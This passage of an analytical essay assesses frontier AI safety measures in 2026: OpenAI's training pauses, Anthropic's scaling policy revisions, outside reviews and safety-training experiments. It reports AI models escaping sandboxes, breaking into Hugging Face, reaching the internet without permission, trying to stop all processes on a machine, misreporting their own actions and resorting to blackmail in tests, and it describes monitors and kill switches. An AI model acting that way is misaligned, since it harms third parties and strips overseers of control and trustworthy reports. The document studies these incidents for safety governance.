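The limit fails the fifth test, which is whether a measure binds the developer even when compliance is against the developer's interests. It restricted Anthropic's customers but not the company's own research. Anthropic estimated that it affected very little traffic, and the company stopped keeping the limit secret as soon as the secrecy began to damage its reputation.

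The limit probably fails the seventh test as well, because Anthropic could easily have added it for business reasons alone. Anthropic already had a contractual rule against building competing models, and any company with such a rule would like a cheap way to enforce it. Anthropic may still have been sincerely worried about acceleration, but the limit is only weak evidence that it was.

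## OpenAI's pauses in training and internal use

Anthropic's limit on AI development work slowed other people's research but not its own. OpenAI interrupted its own research several times in 2026 by halting the training of its best models or taking a model away from its staff, and it also cancelled a release. These actions did not restrict any customer or block a forbidden subject, so they are much harder to describe as content moderation than a filter or an account check is.

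| When, in 2026 | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | A long-running model acted without permission | Staff access to that model |
| Late July to August | Models broke into another company; a new model seemed very good at hacking | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned training run until August 28 |
| September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
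| September 28 | A finished model did badly on tests of honesty and restraint | Its release, permanently |

### A model that kept trying

The first pause involved a general-purpose model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), it then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

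In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules called for posting them on a public website. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it could reach, and published its work. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

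That leak did little harm, but OpenAI learned from such cases that a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. Its controls had judged each action separately, so the company paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. That judgment seems generous, since in one missed case the model tried to shut down every program on the machine that it had permission to stop, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published this account, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

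### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed a much worse incident. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models had escaped their isolation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

The fullest critical account comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that want stricter oversight of OpenAI. About 1,200 agents (copies of an AI system that can use software tools) communicated through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

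OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and by July 7 the company had patched the server and resumed testing. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

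OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on August 18, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A second reason for caution, according to the announcement, was early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned training run while it looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

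OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone now needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated this as a fifth of a whole computing cluster, but it is still a lot of computing power for a company short of chips. The big training run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

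### The September escape and the cancelled release

On September 20, despite the August repairs, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing the new controls.

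The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but it continued for about two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the "kill switch failed", so at least part of the delay was probably technical.

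OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI says the whole pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, it added blocks to two independent layers of the network. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

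By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from earlier in the year. Its agents had taken unauthorized actions on government websites in the United States and Australia, and some had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. In the American cases that Condon describes, the agents seem to have gathered only public information, though in one case they posted it elsewhere without being instructed to.

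On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. The company said it would work on the safety of later models instead. By December it was offering one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public.

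### The rules OpenAI described in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the resulting arrangements. The company now divides a model's life into three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
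| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Training in good behavior, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | The public | Training in good behavior, classifiers and later investigation |

Moving a model from research to internal use gets less public attention than a product launch but may be more dangerous. According to 日本時事新聞, a model that staff use for ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's messages, its source code and the systems that run its business. Isolation then no longer provides protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behavior. Before internal use begins, it therefore tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it tends to behave.

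OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think training models to behave well is dependable enough yet. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and the company has its strongest models look for ways to escape the isolation.

OpenAI also built a central system for halting jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if the system itself fails. The system works whether or not a researcher has written a stop function into a particular program.

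The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how much this speed matters. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, or about six a minute if the attack lasted 48 hours. At that rate, they could take three or four more actions in 35 seconds, but almost 900 in two and a half hours. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to intervene, so being able to halt the agents that quickly would have made little difference in late June, when staff saw suspicious activity and advised against stopping the test.

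The last part of the new system is the safety case, which is normally an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

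The September escape had already tested one such argument. According to the OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Writing the argument down made it easy to see what had gone wrong and what was missing. The assumptions OpenAI listed did not cover how long it would take to end an escape, and detecting one does little good if nobody can end it promptly.

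### Why moderation could not have caught these failures

A moderator starts with something a person has asked for or posted. The model that published its contest entry was trying to win a programming contest, and the one that reached a chatbot in September was practicing web searches. Both requests were innocent, so there would have been no reason for a filter on requests to flag them.

The Hugging Face case is more complicated, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A strict filter might have prevented the attack, but it would also have prevented the test, and OpenAI would have known less about how dangerous its models were.

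Checking the models' answers would not have worked much better, because the harm came from what the models did while producing them. An agent can break out of its sandbox to find the answer to a search task, and the answer itself can still be harmless. There was also no user to ban, and all of this happened before release, when a product's moderation team would normally have nothing to moderate.

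Still, the monitoring that OpenAI added closely resembles content moderation applied inside the company. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity at every word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and need more computing power, and then to people. Anthropic's weapons filters work similarly. When OpenAI's staff use a new model, the company applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it will apply to public use.

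Unlike a moderation classifier, which checks whether material breaks a general rule, OpenAI's monitors mostly have to check whether the model has gone beyond what it was allowed to do, and that depends on the instructions in each case. Publishing a better way to train a small language model is normally welcome. It was wrong in this case only because the model had been instructed to keep the result inside the company, so no list of forbidden content could have included it.

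### Whether this was only IT security

A skeptic could accept all this and still think "frontier safety" is too grand a name for what happened. Isolated networks, limited permissions, activity logs and emergency shutdowns are standard in IT security. Many companies that suffer a break-in take systems offline until they have fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to act, since its software had attacked another company and might do so again.

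The September pause was mostly a security repair, and OpenAI ended it after fixing and testing its network. But IT security usually protects a system from outsiders or unwanted software, whereas OpenAI was protecting other people's systems from its own product, which it was deliberately making more capable. A barrier that stopped last year's model may not stop this year's, so the company can't rely on a single fix.

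Two of OpenAI's decisions also had little to do with network security. It held back its largest training run partly to collect evidence about whether its models were behaving as intended, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own actions. A perfectly secure sandbox would not have addressed either concern. Conventional software can contain bugs, but its developers don't usually have to check whether it reports its own actions accurately.

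The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because both general pauses, which lasted about two weeks and 11 days, followed an escape. In the first case, the model had already misbehaved inside the company before OpenAI withdrew it. Not For Private Gain makes a similar point about the Preparedness Framework, the policy from which OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, so that suitable safeguards would be ready. Astra reached that level before the update, and the company had to work out the safeguards as it went along.

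The main exception is the cancelled release, which OpenAI called off because of test results, with no known harm to the public from that model. The company gave up a product that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, although the delay seems to have been fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra existed soon afterward.

A short pause can be adequate. If 11 days were enough to close the gap and test the repair, a longer pause would have added little. The problem is that OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. It said it would resume when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards, but it had presumably been confident in its existing safeguards in August too.

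### Who can say no

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may accept or reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee sits above those leaders and is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the business. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on the committee's role when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. On safety and security matters, the company's directors are also supposed to consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits.

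The committee has used its power. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, the committee's requests for more information had also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that someone other than the chief executive can delay a launch. But Kolter did not say publicly which models were delayed or why, and the testimony came before the summer's incidents. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. It is not public whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs or had any say in restarting the tests on July 7.

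The committee also has limited resources. Not For Private Gain points out that its members are part-time and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. In September, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees. A committee like this can refuse to approve a launch, because launches happen every few months and come with test results. It is much less able to supervise research, where the important decision may be whether to stop an odd-looking test at short notice, outside working hours.

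In practice, OpenAI depends on its employees to notice and report problems, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. That is one reason the firing of three safety researchers less than two weeks later attracted so much attention. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

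The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to tell an evaluator something important, and outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to know what happened. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, a researcher who is unsure how much to tell METR now has a strong reason to say less.

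About five weeks later, the company gave METR and three other organizations more formal access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure area on site. The rules cover discussions with employees, how disputes are handled and what the assessors may publish. The pilot could make informal conversations less necessary, but in early December it was too new to show whether an assessor could publish a finding that OpenAI strongly disliked.

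None of these people can order a pause from outside the company. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancelled release but said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". California's SB 53 adds little, because the governance framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with it mainly covers models the company has released. OpenAI says the framework applies to internal use only in some cases, when the risk is that a model might get around oversight. The promise to protect against Critical dangers during development is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite.

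### Finding on tests 2, 3, 5 and 6

The second test is whether the danger can come from the model itself. The pauses clearly pass it, because no user was trying to cause harm in any of the incidents that led to them. They also pass the third test, because OpenAI stopped training, internal use and a planned launch, all before public release.

The pauses only partly pass the fifth test, whether a measure binds the developer when complying means giving something up. OpenAI delayed research, used extra computing and lost a product. But it chose to pause, mostly after something had already gone wrong, and no outside rule stopped it from resuming sooner. Anthropic's former promise to pause was at least made in advance. The safety committee's two requests for delay are better evidence of a binding check, though they concerned releases, not training.

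The result on the sixth test, whether outsiders can check the measure, is also mixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce found signs of further incidents that OpenAI had not confirmed, including an apparent attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the weekend of the September escape. Outsiders can therefore detect some of the incidents that reach beyond OpenAI's own systems. But they could not check whether training had stopped or whether the repairs justified restarting it, and the embedded assessors arrived only after both pauses were over.

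## Anthropic's scaling policy and whether it binds the company

OpenAI decided on most of its pauses after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic had tried to decide in advance when it would pause. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

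A scaling policy is supposed to bind the company that wrote it, which is harder than enforcing moderation rules on users. A company can ban users who break its moderation rules, but it interprets its own scaling policy, judges whether it has complied and can rewrite the text.

### The original promise

Under the policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic had to have a stated set of protections in place if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

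One threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy concerned whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic tracked its models' growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It had to test again after a fourfold increase, or after three months of other improvements, and its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute was safely below the threshold, the next test was due at 400 units, and the margin was supposed to last until 600. This would give Anthropic some warning before a model became dangerous, and time to finish the protections. If it did not finish them, it would have to stop training or withhold the model.

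In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one subject it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that they posed minimal risk, which seems right. But it responded partly by loosening the rules. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin, because Anthropic thought nobody could yet predict a model's abilities that precisely. In March 2025 it also gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

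The policy first required stronger protections in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. The ASL-3 protections were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop its classifiers, which is the best evidence that the policy changed what the company did. But eight days before it had to meet the security standard, Anthropic amended it to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a terrorist would be more likely to use a universal jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees were capable of stealing them. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic's ability to change a requirement so close to the deadline means the policy does not bind it tightly.

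### Why Anthropic rewrote it

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automating AI research in its scaling policy. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)).

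The company gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had not acted as the company had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to build the protections that the higher levels required. RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

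Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful will "set the pace", and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others.

Rivals could carry on if Anthropic paused, but the argument against pausing also assumes that a careful developer at the frontier does not speed them up by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Every other developer can make the same argument about Anthropic, and if they all accept it, none will pause first.

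The obvious criticism is that Anthropic dropped its central promise just as keeping it was about to become difficult. It is easy to promise to stop when stopping would require little sacrifice. Anthropic has also written that it knew from the start that one company probably could not build some of the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. The promise was therefore worded as unconditional even though Anthropic was relying on government help to keep it.

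In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly, and it said the situation that worried it had not yet arisen. It considered and rejected defining ASL-4 as whatever it was able to manage, which would have kept the promise's wording but made it meaningless. But it could also have promised to stop for a fixed period, say three months, if it reached a threshold unprepared, whatever its competitors did. That would have set the company back without removing it from the frontier.

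### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment past a threshold without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for future models | Required levels, the higher ones largely undefined | Plans for the company; stronger recommendations for the industry |
| Goals | Preparing for the next required level | A public roadmap, which Anthropic grades itself |
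| Reports | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Some expert input | Full review if a model is "highly capable" and the report is significantly redacted |

For each threshold, the policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second row, on automated research, matters most. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and systematically examine its models for misalignment. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that even the company's own chief executive could not get around its rules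 on use. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company's column mostly lists activities, while the industry's column describes results. Anthropic could therefore do what it said it would by running every security project on its list, even if none of them worked.

The roadmap adds dated goals, which are easier to check. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic aimed, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran from April to September. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. But the roadmap's goals are explicitly "not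 hard commitments", and if Anthropic misses one, it is obliged only to report it.

### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the promise to pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automated research, and it requires delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
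- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It must then hold back until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Suppose a rival is three months behind and has weak safeguards. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic does not have a secure lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic described this situation when it explained why it could not promise to pause, and it is probably the most likely one. In the two situations the appendix covers, Anthropic would lose comparatively little by waiting, since either no rival is close enough to overtake it or all of them have taken on the same burden.

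The wording also lets Anthropic continue when the facts are unclear. Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secret work, and it judges that evidence itself.

In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause in other circumstances too. In the current text, the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This indicates its intentions but does not bind it, since any company is free to pause.

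### Five versions in five months

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy in February and version 3.4 in July. Some of the changes between those versions strengthened outside control. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. Version 3.4 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)) requires the company to disclose every redaction. But it guarantees access to unredacted reports to only 200 or more employees, where previously everyone with regular clearance had it. Anthropic explained that some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely. It still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

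The most important edits were to the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity.

Version 3.4 sets out two alternatives. One is a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, if automation plausibly explains it and it seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

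The same revision excludes a case that some readers might have counted as meeting the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI but stays steady with AI's help, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This reasoning is sound, but a company that redefines a threshold while approaching it invites suspicion, even if each edit is sensible.

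### The threshold is met

The suspicion turned out to be at least partly unfair, because Anthropic declared in a November securities filing for its stock market listing that it had met the revised threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

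The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. It is reasonable to base a safety decision on what the company expects, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished.

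The requirements for external review and for delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes cross the threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold but has not said that any existing model crosses it, so it could argue that those requirements do not apply yet. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Until February, Anthropic's policy barred it from training or deploying a model past a threshold without adequate safeguards. The policy now calls for the planned security projects, logs and assessments when a model meets the threshold, and some of that work was already under way.

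### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment section, Anthropic presents its argument as eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that existing controls would probably limit the damage if it did occur. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than it thinks. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the system being assessed.

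Few moderation reports contain anything like these eight claims. The claims describe Anthropic's models, and new evidence could refute any of them, whereas a count of banned accounts describes what a company did. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that in the report Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic promises in the policy to maintain the filters against weapons, and outsiders would have had little chance of discovering such a lapse.

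Anthropic's risk report does not list hacking as a core threat, which Zvi Mowshowitz finds odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking either, so it did not require Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April. The decision to withhold it, one of the most conspicuous restrictions any developer has placed on a model, depended on the company's judgment at the time.

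### What METR could and could not check

METR, which had criticized the February report's section on automated research, also examined the August report, with access to a private version and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

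The disagreement was about a very small difference. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In the policy's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. The new threshold is still ambiguous, even though Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old thresholds were ambiguous.

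METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the confidential material it removed might help rival developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose that redactions had occurred. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

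METR's review appeared almost twelve weeks after the report. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days when its policy requires a review, but even that would be slow for a company whose research may be moving twice as fast as before. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not.

### A delay the policy did not require

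On November 30, twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first main stage of training for its next model until at least January. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

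Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's own column in the policy contains no such delay, so the company did more than it had promised. This weakens the charge that it rewrote the policy to avoid ever having to stop. It also suggests that one developer can tolerate a short delay while its competitors continue, which the February rewrite had called into question. The delay may not have hurt the company much. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but rumors of a breakthrough in its cryptography research were circulating then, so the rise does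 not prove that investors approved of the delay.

Anthropic's general record did not persuade some of its critics. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the listing. These critics mainly objected to Anthropic using AI to build more capable AI, and a 14-day wait would do little to satisfy them.

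### How it differs from terms of service

Anthropic can change its scaling policy, just as a company can change its terms of service. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, but no outsider can prevent it. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. If the company breaks the policy, no regulator clearly has the authority to punish it. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document, so the law probably doesn't cover the scaling policy itself.

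The differences are mostly measures that make it easier to notice when Anthropic breaks a promise. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy with its changes marked and usually explains them, so anyone can trace how the promise to pause narrowed. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its models are safe.

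These arrangements work only if someone reacts, and Amodei describes one way that can happen. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often then become interested in the practice. Anthropic could likewise lose recruits if it abandoned a commitment, provided that they noticed and had somewhere better to go. They would have no better option if every developer loosened its policy at once.

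Other developers' frameworks are no stricter on this point. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to accept risk that remains after safeguards, and Google DeepMind says its highest recommended level of security makes sense only if the whole field adopts it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gave up a stronger promise than most of its competitors had made, which moved it closer to their position. The policy now resembles a company's published climate targets more than a page of terms, because it is specific enough that Anthropic would be embarrassed to miss its commitments, but Anthropic can revise them when they become inconvenient.

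### Finding on tests 4, 5 and 6

The policy partly passes the fourth test, which concerns measured ability and claims that could turn out to be false. Its threshold for automated research includes a number, METR could dispute Anthropic's estimate, and Anthropic eventually concluded that it had met the threshold. But that conclusion rests on forecasts Anthropic has not published.

The fifth test is whether a measure binds the developer when complying requires a significant sacrifice. The versions before February 2026 passed as written, though Anthropic never had to pause to comply with them. The current version mostly fails because it requires delay only where Anthropic would sacrifice fairly little by delaying. The postponed training run is evidence that the company is willing to make a sacrifice, but it could change its mind at any time.

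The policy partly passes the sixth test, which is whether outsiders can check it. METR read the private report and published a disagreement. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for OpenAI's pauses. The public still cannot see most of the evidence, and Anthropic decides what to remove.

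## Experiments on safety training and safety benchmarks

In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it had missed. Whether that is true depends partly on how well safety training works. Developers train chatbots largely by rewarding acceptable answers, which is close to content moderation. But when the OpenAI model published its contest entry against instructions, the problem was its action, and its answers may have been polite. Several experiments have tested whether training a model on good answers also makes it act safely when it works on its own.

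### Training on advice and training on the test

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas where they could take actions. In one, a model learns from company emails that the man about to have it wiped is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools and, though sufficient for a chatbot, was not enough for an agent.

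Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved on three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
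| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | near zero |

Every example in the second row showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet the training made little difference. Adding the reasons helped far more. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only suggests what to do. Even so, this data worked as well as the largest set of imitation tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the material. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When trained on the unrevised drafts, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

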